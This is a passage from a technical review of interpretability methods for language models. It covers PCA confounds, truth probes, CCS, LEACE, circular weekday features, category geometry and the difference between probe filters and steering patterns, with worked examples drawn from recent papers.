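A researcher can make a concept appear on PC1 only by reducing the variance from other sources. Suppose the total variance along the concept direction is 5. In a varied collection of texts, topic might have a variance of 25 and length a variance of 10, so a plot of the first two components would not show the concept. If the researcher uses a single template and these variances fall to 2 and 1, the concept becomes PC1. A probe along the concept direction would be equally accurate in both cases.

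A template holds the topic and grammar constant, and reading every activation at the full stop holds the token constant. This probably explains why Marks and Tegmark's plots were cleaner on template datasets than on messier ones. Directions with less variance appear in later principal components, as the XOR of two features did in Marks's plots.

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) built contrast sets on a much larger scale. For each of 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as compassion and cruelty, they had language models invent shared setups and write two stories from each, one for each side. This produced about two million stories in five languages.

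Their measurements on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, give an idea of how much variance this matching avoids. For each pair of opposites, they compared the lengths of two vectors. The contrast vector runs between the pair's two story averages. The situation vector, which represents what the two sides share, runs from the average of all stories to the midpoint of those two averages. In the middle layers, the situation vector was typically 0.95 times as long as the contrast vector. Each side's average lies half the contrast vector's length from the midpoint, so if a researcher pooled the stories from all pairs, the situations would contribute about $0.95^2/0.5^2 \approx 3.6$ times as much variance in total as the contrasts.

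But matching doesn't hold everything else fixed. In the English stories about admitting or hiding an error, "sorry" appeared in 39 of the 200 stories where someone admits it and in none where someone hides it. A classifier using only the frequencies of words and word pairs separated the two sides with a median AUROC of 0.986 across all pairs. For ten pairs, Scherbakov and colleagues replaced the 60 most distinctive words with neutral nouns such as "thing" and recomputed the mean difference. In eight cases, the new direction had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with the old one, and the lowest of the ten was 0.78. The directions therefore depend on more than a few distinctive words, but PCA on a contrast set can still pick up any difference that consistently accompanies the concept.

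### PCA on paired differences

With matched pairs, a researcher can also subtract one activation from the other before running PCA. Write the activations in pair $i$ as

$$x_i^+ = m_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta + e_i, \qquad x_i^- = m_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta + e_i'$$

where $m_i$ is what the two texts share and $e_i$ and $e_i'$ are independent noise. Their difference is $\delta + e_i - e_i'$, so the shared part cancels no matter how much it varies between pairs.

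The catch is that PCA normally begins by subtracting the average. The average difference is $\delta$, so this step removes the concept itself. PC1 then shows how the contrast *varies* from pair to pair. To keep the concept, a researcher can skip the centring, or reverse the sign of a random half of the differences so that they average about zero. If $\Sigma_e$ is the covariance of the noise and $\Sigma_m$ that of the shared parts, PCA then works on the first of these matrices instead of the second:

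$$\text{paired: } \delta\delta^{T} + 2\Sigma_e \qquad\qquad \text{pooled: } \tfrac{1}{4}\delta\delta^{T} + \Sigma_m + \Sigma_e$$

Pairing makes the concept's term four times as large, only doubles the noise, and removes $\Sigma_m$ completely.

A plot by Scherbakov and colleagues probably shows the effect of centring. They plotted the paired differences for four concepts on their first two principal components, and the Mandarin stories formed a cluster apart from the English, Spanish, German and Russian ones. In the middle layers, Mandarin's offset is only 9 to 12% as long as the concept vector, but it can still dominate a plot because PCA first subtracts the contrast that all the languages share.

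### Massive activations in ordinary text

In ordinary text, PC1 often has little to do with meaning. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) measured the variance of activations on Wikipedia articles. At layer 3 of Pythia-160M, a small language model, PC1 accounted for 92.7% of the variance and PC2 for 0.8%. In three untrained copies, PC1 accounted for 3.8 to 4.9%. Training therefore creates this dominant direction, but it isn't a concept in the usual sense.

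Massive activations can dominate the first principal component (PC1). These are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens, and they often appear regardless of what the text is about. Early MLP layers produce them, and attention heads in later layers attend heavily to these tokens. Suppose these tokens make up 1% of the total ($p = 0.01$) and lie 50 times as far from the other tokens as those tokens typically lie from their own average. By the variance formula, they contribute $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 50^2 \approx 25$ times as much variance as everything else combined, which gives PC1 about 96% of the total.

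In some models, the problem comes mostly from the first token of each text. Delisle and Tan recomputed PC1 without that token, and again without special tokens such as the marker for the start of a text.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first token | Without special tokens either |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
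| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

In Pythia and Qwen, other tokens must be responsible for most of the effect.

PC1 explained at most 1.4% of the variation in the current word's frequency on held-out data in the eight models tested, while the rest of the activation explained more than 91%. But the models do depend on PC1. When Delisle and Tan replaced its value in Llama 3.1 8B with the overall average, prediction loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61. When they used the average for each token position instead, the loss stayed at 2.60. Llama's predictions therefore seem to depend on PC1's average value at each position, and hardly at all on how PC1 differs between texts at the same position.

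A large share of explained variance can therefore be misleading. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many candidate features. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1.

Studies that use contrast sets should mostly avoid the problem because they typically take one activation per text at the same late token. If that token has a massive activation in every text, centring removes most of it. Researchers who run PCA on every token in a text don't have this protection.

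### Quiet directions and loud ones

Even without massive activations, concepts may not have high variance. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) argue in *Concepts Whisper* that word-level concepts lie in low-variance directions. They computed mean differences for 27 concepts, such as verb endings and pairs of languages, in 17 models. In every model, these vectors lay more in the low-variance directions than they would if spread evenly across all directions. Random vectors did too, but the concept vectors did so more strongly in 13 of the 17 models.

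Acharya and colleagues measured how much the rows of the output matrix, one per token, vary along each direction, rather than how much the activations vary. Activations can vary a lot along a direction where the rows hardly vary, for example if that direction holds information that later layers use but that barely affects the token scores directly. Acharya and colleagues warn that PCA plots may miss concepts, but plots of activations depend on the covariance of the activations, which they leave for future work.

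*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) used the variance of activations across prompts. In 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, the output direction of the token that the model was about to predict was nearly at right angles to the main variance axes. That alone is weak evidence, since two random directions in thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles. The stronger evidence is that when the prompts were more diverse, the main axes became less useful for telling groups of prompts apart and the prediction direction became more useful. We would expect this from the variance condition, because diverse prompts add nuisance variance.

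The directions most useful for predicting brain activity can also differ from those with the most variance. In *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, Paris and Finn (2026) used language model activations to predict the brain activity of people listening to speech. A subspace with 1 to 3% of the original dimensions predicted it as well as the full activations, but principal components needed substantially more dimensions to match this.

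The best direct evidence in the other direction comes from Scherbakov and colleagues, who measured how much activations in Qwen3-8B varied from token to token along about 1,000 directions per layer, including concept vectors, principal axes and random directions. Activations varied more along the concept vectors than along the random directions. The expected variance along a random direction equals the average over all directions, so the concept vectors had above-average variance in this test. However, the 32 stories used in the test probably came from the collection the researchers had written to express such concepts, which may have increased the variance along these vectors.

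These findings are compatible because activations can vary more along a concept direction than along a typical direction and still vary far less than along PC1, especially if a few axes account for most of the total variance. The variance of the output matrix's rows along the concept direction is a different quantity from the variance of the activations.

### PCA against other methods on AxBench

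If PCA depends on contrast sets to remove other variance, it should do badly when the texts differ in many ways. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this indirectly with 500 concepts on two Gemma 2 models. For each concept, it used 72 answers that another model had written to include the concept, and 72 ordinary answers from Gemma to other questions. The two groups were not matched in topic, and many answers in the first group mentioned the concept in only a few words.

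On new passages, the mean difference detected concepts with an average AUROC of 0.942, and a linear probe scored 0.940. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914. PCA scored 0.652, and at one layer of the larger model it scored 0.559, not much better than chance. Wu and colleagues still call PCA's performance impressive for a method that doesn't use labels.

The variety of the texts is a more likely explanation for the low score than the absence of negative passages, since adding those passages made no significant difference. PCA was originally run on all the tokens of the positive passages alone. With $p = 1$, the term $p(1-p)|\delta|^2$, which comes from the difference between the two groups of passages, vanishes. PCA could then find the concept only through differences between tokens *within* the positive passages.

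Wu and colleagues also tested linear artificial tomography (LAT), which runs PCA on differences between activations. LAT scored 0.712. They paired the activations at random, which gives up the main advantage of pairing. The difference between two independent activations has twice the covariance of the activations, $2C$, so it has the same principal components. This version of LAT differs from ordinary PCA only because it scales every difference to the same length. Scaling reduces the influence of outliers, which may be why LAT did slightly better than ordinary PCA.

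LAT can work well on more uniform material. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) repeated earlier experiments that used LAT with PCA to answer multiple-choice questions. With the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, LAT scored 92.5% on easy science questions, almost exactly the published score. On a reading test, it scored 62.7%, below the published 72.1%.

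AxBench also scores steering, on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines how well an answer expresses the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. PCA scored 0.105, the mean difference 0.239 and prompting the model 0.894. PCA did better in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), which tested three models. It raised the score by 193% over the unsteered model, close to the 198% of the best other existing method, while the paper's own method raised it by 404%. PCA's gain fell to 96% when the answers also had to meet a fairly strict standard for fluency and instruction-following. The two papers use different scales, so their results don't show how much better PCA did in the second.

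### What a clean plot can establish

A clean split on PC1 is in one respect better evidence than a probe's perfect training score, because PCA doesn't use the labels and so can't overfit to them. With random labels, the two groups would overlap on PC1 even with far fewer texts than dimensions. In the spiked covariance model, the classes are as far apart in the plot as they would be for new texts. The evidence is weaker if a researcher checks dozens of layers and shows only the best plot.

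A clean split therefore means that something that differs between the groups is among the largest sources of variance at that layer and token in that dataset. Suppose true and false statements are 6 standard deviations apart, so the concept adds a variance of 9. If a researcher mixes in nine times as many unrelated texts that lie, on average, halfway between the classes, the concept's contribution falls to 0.9 and the concept will probably disappear from the plot. The model hasn't changed, and a probe can separate the original statements as well as before.

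The plot also doesn't show what the difference is. Scherbakov and colleagues found that the largest direction among their 1,036 concept vectors ran roughly from bad to good. It accounted for 23 to 25% of the vectors' total squared length in each of three models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vector for earning or breaking trust had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with this direction, and the vector for collaboration or sabotage had a similarity of 0.87. Two clean clusters in a plot for either concept might therefore largely reflect whether the stories were pleasant.

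If groups overlap in a plot of the first two principal components, that is weak evidence that they can't be separated. Two unrelated features that vary more than the concept can hide a difference that a probe detects with 98% accuracy. Removing the leading components and fitting a new probe shows how much of the detectable difference those components contained. In Marks and Tegmark's test on LLaMA-13B, they contained nearly all of it.

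## What separation says about the shape of a concept

Fitting a linear probe produces a single direction whatever the activations look like, so an accurate probe can't show that the model represents the concept along one direction. The concept could take up several dimensions, lie on a curve, or have different directions in different kinds of text, and a probe fitted on one dataset might be just as accurate in each case.

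### Truth in harder statements

If truth has one direction, a probe fitted on simple statements should also work on complicated ones. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tested this on four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They used Marks and Tegmark's city statements and added counting and arithmetic tasks. Their main results are for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. For each task, the last column of the table gives the share of the variance at layer 25 of 32 that lies along the direction of a probe fitted on that task.

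| Task | Example | Variance along the probe |
|---|---|---|
| City | "The city of Paris is in France." | 17.0% |
| Negated city | "The city of Paris is not in Australia." | 13.6% |
| Two cities | Two city statements joined by "and" | 29.3% |
| Counting, two cities | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." | 3.3% |
| Counting, five cities | The same with a list of five | 1.1% |
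| Two counts, six cities | "Exactly 2 … in Germany and 1 in Greece: …" | 1.1% |
| One-step sum | "37 + 15 = 52." | 1.0% |
| Two-step sum | "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48." | 0.7% |
| Three-step sum | "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13." | 0.5% |

Probes for the first four tasks became nearly perfect in the early to middle layers, while probes for the others reached their best scores much later. At layer 25, a probe separates correct from incorrect one-step sums well, but a direction perpendicular to the probe's has more than 30 times as much variance, so a principal component plot would probably miss the concept.

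How well truth probes transferred to negated statements depended heavily on the layer. In layers 4 to 10, probes fitted on plain city statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, meaning they scored nearly every false negation above the true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked well on negations. Building on work by Bürger and colleagues, Poulis and colleagues measured two truth directions, one that is the same for plain and negated statements and one that flips. At layer 7, the flipping direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the shared direction about 10%. At layer 12 both explained about 33%, and by layer 16 the shared direction explained more. If the two directions are perpendicular, the signal that carries over to negations is proportional to the variance along the shared direction minus the variance along the flipping one, as with the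 XOR directions. It should therefore be negative at layer 7, near zero at layer 12 and positive after that. Bürger and colleagues had described truth as two-dimensional after studying only layer 12, but Poulis and colleagues think the two-dimensional structure was a passing stage in the model's computation.

At layer 25, a probe fitted only on one-step sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three tasks about cities that didn't involve counting. Sums and city statements have almost no wording in common, so this is some of the best evidence for a shared truth direction. But a probe fitted on counting two cities scored 0.57 on counting five cities, while a probe fitted on the five-city task scored 0.82. Probes fitted on two-step sums scored below 0.65 on three-step sums. For counting, performance dropped as soon as the list had three cities. With only two, the model can check each city separately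 without counting.

A lack of ability in the model could explain the counting failure. Poulis and colleagues rule this out because a probe can read the answer from the model's activations, but they didn't check what the models answered, and the probe's score of 0.82 is well below the scores on simple statements. If the model often miscounts, its activations don't contain the right answer in those cases, and no truth direction could recover it. The harder statements are also longer, so length could account for some of the drop.

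The prompt also changed the directions. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For the three simpler city tasks, the probe directions under the two formats were almost at right angles. The directions stayed close to the original ones when the question was kept but "Answer:" was left out. Formats that ended in "Answer:" without a question about truth also changed the directions, though less. This suggests that much of the change comes from reading the activation at a point where the model is about to reply. Even so, the probes' accuracy on plain and negated city statements fell sharply only in certain layers, so nearly perpendicular probes can still be reading related information.

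Other recent tests also found partial transfer, according to a summary by Poulis and colleagues. Liu and colleagues (2024) found that probes fitted on one task generalize poorly, but that training on more than 40 datasets helps. Bao and colleagues (2025) found strong transfer across simple logical changes to a statement and weaker transfer to general-knowledge questions. Haller and colleagues (2025) found that altering the input statements makes truth probes unreliable. Ying and colleagues (2026) found limited transfer between kinds of truth, such as empirical, logical and fictional, and proposed that models have truth directions of varying generality. That proposal fits the results better than either a single universal direction or a separate direction for every dataset.

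### Many accurate probes at right angles

A probe can also work well without being the only one that does. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method by Burns and colleagues, looks for truth without labels. It gives the model each question twice, once answered "yes" and once "no", and fits a linear probe that assigns the two versions probabilities $p_0$ and $p_1$. The loss is

$$L = \min(p_0,p_1)^2 + (p_0+p_1-1)^2$$

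which is lowest when one answer gets a probability of 1 and the other 0.

The 2023 forum post *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports an experiment that fitted twenty CCS probes in sequence, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. On UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter question-answering model, the first probe was 92% accurate and the second 91%, and accuracy fell only slightly over all twenty. The post describes perpendicular probes as using completely different information and concludes that the model has many truth-like features.

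Probes with perpendicular weights can detect the same information. Suppose a model stores truth as a single number, so that every true statement has the activation (1, 1) and every false one has (−1, −1). The probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, and both classify every statement correctly, even though all the activations lie on one line. In a thousand dimensions, a thousand perpendicular probes could all detect one stored number.

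Now suppose each coordinate also has its own independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.

| Probe | d' | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2.00 | 84% |
| (0, 1) | 2.00 | 84% |
| (1, 1), the mean difference | 2.83 | 92% |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 50% |

Here the first two probes have partly different information, and adding them together helps. This can be seen by comparing which statements each probe gets wrong, but not from their accuracies alone. Two 84% probes with independent noise give the same answer on about 73% of statements, while two probes reading the same noisy number would give the same answer on all of them. In reply to the post, a CCS author made the similar point that he considered all twenty probes equivalent for his purposes if they sorted statements into roughly the same two groups.

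If noise is equal and independent in every direction, only a limited number of perpendicular probes can separate a concept well. Their squared cosines with the difference between the class means sum to at most 1, so twenty probes that are each 90% accurate require class means about $2.56\sqrt{20} \approx 11.5$ standard deviations apart. Real activations have much less noise in some directions than in others, and a probe can be accurate along a low-noise direction even if little of the difference between the means lies along it.

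The post also tested probes with random weights and no training. They averaged about 75% on some easy datasets, although CCS can't tell which of its two groups is the true one, so the scoring swaps the labels whenever accuracy is below 50%. A rough calculation shows what such a score would require. If the noise is bell-shaped and spread over many directions, the average accuracy of random probes is

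$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{|\delta|}{2\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}}\right)$$

where $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$ is the total within-class variance. For two equal classes, this reaches 75% when the difference between the classes makes up half of all the variance. The concept would then be very likely to appear on PC1, so random probes and principal components succeed for much the same reason. The CCS author also took the result as a sign that truth can be very prominent in activations, but doubted that random probes would do as well on most models and datasets.

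### Why removing the mean difference removes everything

In another of the post's experiments, projecting out the mean difference between true and false statements lowered the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes to about 50%. The post concludes that one direction contains all the linearly available information about truth. A commenter replied that this may be a fact about linear algebra rather than language models, and showed the same effect on artificial data in which two separate coordinates carried the label.

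In the toy case with eight statements, removing the mean difference erases more of the separation than removing a more accurate probe. The mean difference is (5, 0), so removing it leaves only the second coordinate, where the false statements and the true ones both have the values 3, −3, −1 and 1. No classifier could tell the groups apart from these values. The discriminant direction, (5, −4), classified all eight statements correctly. If we remove it instead, the remaining direction is (4, 5), along which the false statements score 27, −27, −1 and 1 and the true ones score 47, −7, 19 and 21. A threshold of 10 still classifies six of the eight correctly, because removing the discriminant direction doesn't make the class averages equal.

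The general result is behind LEACE, a method for erasing concepts from activations that Belrose and colleagues published in 2023. It says that the class averages are equal if and only if no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss. A loss is convex if the loss at an average of two predictions is never higher than the average of their losses. Half of the proof takes one line. If every class $z$ has the same average activation $\mu$, then for any weights $w$ and threshold term $b$,

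$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(w\cdot x+b,\,z)\mid z\big] \;\ge\; L(w\cdot\mu+b,\,z)$$

by convexity. The right side is the loss from predicting the constant $w\cdot\mu+b$ for every text, so the linear predictor can't do better than that constant.

The theorem covers logistic regression, squared error and the loss of a support vector machine, but not nonlinear classifiers, which can still use differences in the spread or shape of the classes. It also requires the class averages to be equal in the population on which the loss is measured. Equalizing them on the training texts makes them only approximately equal on new texts.

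Accuracy isn't a convex loss, so a linear classifier can be accurate even when both classes have the same average. For example, suppose nine out of ten true statements are at 1 on a line and the tenth is at −9, while nine out of ten false statements are at −1 and the tenth is at 9. Both classes average 0, so logistic regression gives the coordinate a weight of zero and predicts 50% for everything. Yet a threshold at 0 classifies 90% of the statements correctly. If instead only one in a hundred is an outlier, at −99 for true statements and 99 for false ones, the averages are still 0 and accuracy rises to 99%. Accuracy can't reach 100% while the averages are equal, because a boundary with every true statement on one side and every false one on the other would also separate their averages.

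So the collapse to 50% isn't evidence that a model represents truth along one line. The same thing would happen if we labelled the statements by whether the city's name has an even number of letters. Marks and Tegmark's removal of the leading principal components is more informative, because PCA finds those directions without using the labels, and removing them doesn't automatically make the class averages equal.

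### Weekdays on a circle

When a concept has more than two values, a set of accurate probes can hide how the values are arranged. Suppose a model places the seven days of the week at equal distances around a circle, with day $k$ at $(\cos 2\pi k/7, \sin 2\pi k/7)$. A probe pointing at Monday scores 1 on Monday, 0.62 on Sunday and Tuesday, and less on the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday perfectly. The same works for every other day. A researcher with seven perfect probes might conclude that the model has seven separate features, even though the days take up only two dimensions.

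A straight line in the plane can divide the days into two groups in 44 of the 128 possible ways, those where each group is a run of consecutive days. For example, it can separate Saturday and Sunday from the rest, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday. Real activations have thousands of other coordinates that could make the remaining divisions possible, so even this limit may not show up in probe accuracy.

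Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for irreducible features with several dimensions in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They call such a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude would split into independent parts, and breeds of dog into parts that never occur together. To find candidates, they grouped the directions of sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity and scored how irreducible each group looked. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the one for weekdays ranked 9th, years of the 20th century 15th and months 28th. When plotted, these groups formed circles in calendar order, usually on PC2 and PC3, while PC1 showed how strongly the feature was present.

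A circular PCA plot of the days of the week isn't strong evidence by itself that the model uses the circle in its computation. If the similarity between two days' activations depends only on how far apart they are in the week, and falls with distance, then the two leading principal components of the seven days are a sine and a cosine, which place the days on a circle.

Engels and colleagues therefore intervened on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the 49 weekday questions and 143 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. They fitted a probe that maps the first five principal components to positions on a circle, then used it to replace, say, Monday's position with Thursday's. They set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing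 the whole activation with one from a Thursday prompt. It usually worked better than replacing all five components, though that replacement left the original day in the rest of the activation, which may have weakened its effect.

When the activation was moved to points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended on the point's angle. This requires two dimensions because no single weighted sum of the activation's values gives the angle. Interventions also worked in the plane that the autoencoder had found without weekday labels. At layer 8, they changed the score difference between the old and new answers by 2.01, compared with 2.58 for the fitted circle. At layer 6, interventions in the autoencoder's plane still had an effect of 2.32, while those using the circle fitted at layer 8 had almost none.

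GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 weekday and 10 month questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing. A concept can evidently have this shape in a model that can't use it for calendar arithmetic. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable features of this kind and couldn't tell whether such features are rare or their search missed them. The circle contradicts the claim that every feature has just one dimension, but it is compatible with the broader form of the linear representation hypothesis because it lies in a two-dimensional subspace.

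### Concepts that stand out only when needed

A concept's geometry can also change while a model is writing its answer. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) tested Ministral 3 8B Reasoning on 256 nested logical expressions. Each was a larger version of "((True and False) or (True xor True))", with 31 operations. The model worked through the operations in a fixed order and got all 31 right in 98% of the expressions. At each step, Chun and colleagues grouped the activations by the correct result of one chosen operation and measured how separable the two groups were.

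Manifold capacity measures how easily groups of activations can be separated, without requiring a fitted probe. The activations are projected onto random subspaces of different sizes to find how many dimensions a flat boundary through the origin needs to separate the groups. If it needs about $N^*$ dimensions, the capacity is $2/N^*$. By Cover's theorem, 256 points with random labels need about 128 dimensions, for a capacity of 0.016. A concept that dominates the activations needs far fewer dimensions, so its capacity is higher.

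At layer 20, the capacity for an operation's result rose sharply just before the model wrote that result. It then fell to near the random baseline and rose again, less strongly, when a later operation required the result. But probes fitted at each step remained more than 90% accurate through the next two operations. The same pattern appeared when the model read a paragraph about an applicant and decided whether the person met certain criteria. It also appeared when Chun and colleagues made the model write asterisks instead of the intermediate values, so the second rise wasn't just preparation for repeating those values.

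Low capacity doesn't prove that the model can't use information about a concept, although Chun and colleagues interpret the gap as a difference between retaining information and having it ready for use. Random projections mix all directions together, so a concept's capacity falls if its share of the variance shrinks. A probe can instead choose weights that avoid the higher-variance directions. For the same reason, a concept can disappear from PC1 and still be separable. Attention heads also have trained weights, so they may be able to read a low-variance direction just as a probe does.

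Of the 31 operations, 16 work on the given True and False values, and the other 15 combine two earlier results, a left one and a right one. The direction separating true from false for the left input was similar across operations, and so was the direction for the right input. But the direction for an operation's own result differed between operations, and it changed between when the model computed the result and when it used it again. A result therefore seems to move to a direction for its current role, such as "left input". The similarities are better evidence than the differences, because boundaries fitted to 256 points in thousands of dimensions are partly arbitrary and can easily differ by chance.

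### Do categories form simplices?

The remaining question is whether a geometric pattern is special to meaningful concepts. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) studied the output vectors that a model uses to score tokens. In an early abstract, they said that simple categories such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish form simplices. A simplex is the simplest shape with a given number of corners, such as a triangle for three or a tetrahedron for four. In the ICLR 2025 version, they refer more generally to polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides. The corners of these polytopes are the vectors of the category's members.

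Their theory also predicts right angles between levels of a hierarchy. Making a word more likely to be an animal shouldn't affect whether it is a mammal or a bird, so the vector for "animal" should be perpendicular to the difference between "mammal" and "bird". They tested the predictions on Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, using categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. Before measuring angles, they rescaled the output vectors to have equal variance in every direction, a step called whitening.

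*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique from December 2024, argues that these results are trivially true in high dimensions. The same code produced the same right angles and simplices for five nonsense categories, each with about 100 unrelated objects. It also produced them for animal categories in an untrained output matrix.

It isn't hard to see why. Suppose whitening makes all the word vectors perpendicular and gives them length 1, and suppose a category's vector is the average of its words. Take any $n$ words and any subset of them, with averages $m$ and $m'$. Then

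$$m\cdot m' = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad m\cdot m = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad m\cdot(m'-m) = 0$$

so the larger group's vector is perpendicular to the step from it to the smaller group, whatever the words mean. Gemma 2B has about 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be perpendicular, but random vectors in that many dimensions are nearly so. Simplices are even easier to get, since any four points that don't lie in one plane are the corners of a tetrahedron.

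A coauthor of the original paper replied that a plot in the critique, which seemed to show sadness at right angles to the difference between sadness and joy, hadn't used a vector for joy. With both vectors estimated, sadness and joy had a cosine of 0.22, about ten times what two random directions would typically give, so the emotion words do have something in common. Sadness and the difference had a cosine of 0.68, close to the 0.71 they would have if sadness and joy were perpendicular and equal in length. This corrects the plot but doesn't explain the nonsense categories. The coauthor agreed that the experiments had lacked baselines, and a revised version of the paper added them.

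One control in the published version answers part of the criticism well. Park and colleagues estimated a vector for each of 593 noun categories from some of its words and tested it on the rest. They scaled the scores so that the theory predicts 1 for words in the category and 0 for words outside it. The held-out words scored close to 1 on average, and random words scored close to 0. When they shuffled the output vectors among the words, the pattern disappeared. A nonsense category should also fail this test, because its held-out members have nothing in common with those used to estimate the vector.

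Despite the criticism, the trained model does give words in a category something linear in common. Simplices and right angles add little to this conclusion unless they are clearer than in random groups of words. The evidence for a weekday circle is stronger because changing the angle changed the model's answer. The transfer from sums to cities is evidence that some tasks share a truth direction, but the failures on longer lists and sums leave it unclear how widely that direction is shared.

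## Whether the direction that reads a concept can change it

Moving an activation around the weekday circle changed the model's answer, but attempts to change answers with accurate truth probes have had more mixed results. In Marks and Tegmark's interventions on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the direction found by logistic regression changed the model's answers much less than the mean difference did. They had expected this because logistic regression finds a direction that tilts away from unrelated features. A similar tilt occurs well outside language models.

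### Weights that cancel noise

Brain researchers have the same problem when they fit linear classifiers to recordings from many sensors. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) shows that a sensor can get a large weight even if the brain area there is not involved in the task. Large weights are commonly read as signs of involvement, and a surgeon who used them to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue. In the paper's simplest example, one sensor records the signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second recording from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best classifier gives the sensors weights of 1 and −1, although the second contains no signal. In another example, the sensor without any signal gets twice the weight of the sensor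 that has it.

Haufe and colleagues call the classifier's weights a filter, and the way the signal appears in the data a pattern. With two classes, the pattern is the difference between the class means. A filter has to suppress noise as well as pick up the signal, and suppressing noise makes its direction differ from the pattern's.

For a numerical example, suppose that activations have two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$. True statements are higher than false ones by 1 on $x_1$ and don't differ on $x_2$, so the mean difference is (1, 0). Within each class, both coordinates have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. A probe that uses only $x_1$ has a $d'$ of 1 and an AUROC of $\Phi(1/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.76$. The discriminant direction is

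$$\Sigma^{-1}\delta = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

Subtracting $0.9x_2$ leaves the gap between the averages at 1 but cuts the noise variance to $1 + 0.81 - 1.62 = 0.19$. This raises $d'$ to $1/\sqrt{0.19} \approx 2.29$ and the AUROC to 0.95.

Suppose a researcher steers with this probe. Starting from the average false activation, she adds a multiple of (1, −0.9) until the result has the same probe score as the average true activation. This takes a step of about (0.55, −0.50), which moves the activation only 55% of the way to the true average along $x_1$. The rest of the change in score comes from $x_2$, which carries no information about truth by itself. If $x_2$ represents the text's formality, she has changed that too. Adding the mean difference instead would have moved the activation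 exactly to the true average.

Haufe and colleagues give a formula for converting a filter $w$ into its pattern, $a \propto Cw$, where $C$ is the covariance of all the activations. With classes of equal size, the formula turns the filter (1, −0.9) into the pattern (0.44, 0), which points along the mean difference. The filter and pattern point in the same direction if the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but activations are far from meeting that condition.

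The mean difference may still not be the better steering vector, because the pattern describes how activations differ between texts, while steering depends on what the later layers do with them. If a later layer computed $x_1 - 0.9x_2$ as a truth score, a step of length 1 along the probe's direction would raise the score by 1.35, while a step of the same length along the mean difference would raise it by only 1.

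### The causal inner product

We do know how a model reads its final activation. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, used this to work out how the reading and steering directions for that activation are related. As in the account by Jiang and colleagues, $f(x)$ is the vector for a context and $g(y)$ is the vector for a token.

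Suppose that $g(\text{queen}) - g(\text{king})$ and all similar differences are parallel, as that account predicts, and call their shared direction $r_W$, where $W$ is the concept "female". Then $r_W$ acts as a linear probe on the context vector. One advantage over a fitted probe is that $r_W$ could not learn to use a text's language as a cue for "female", as a fitted probe could if the French texts in its dataset were mostly about men.

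The steering vector $s_W$ is a difference between context vectors, such as those for "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". It should change the odds of female words and nothing else. Park and colleagues proved that this requires

$$s_W\cdot r_W > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad s_W\cdot r_Z = 0$$

for every concept $Z$ that can vary freely of $W$. They call such concepts causally separable. "Female" and "French" are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations.

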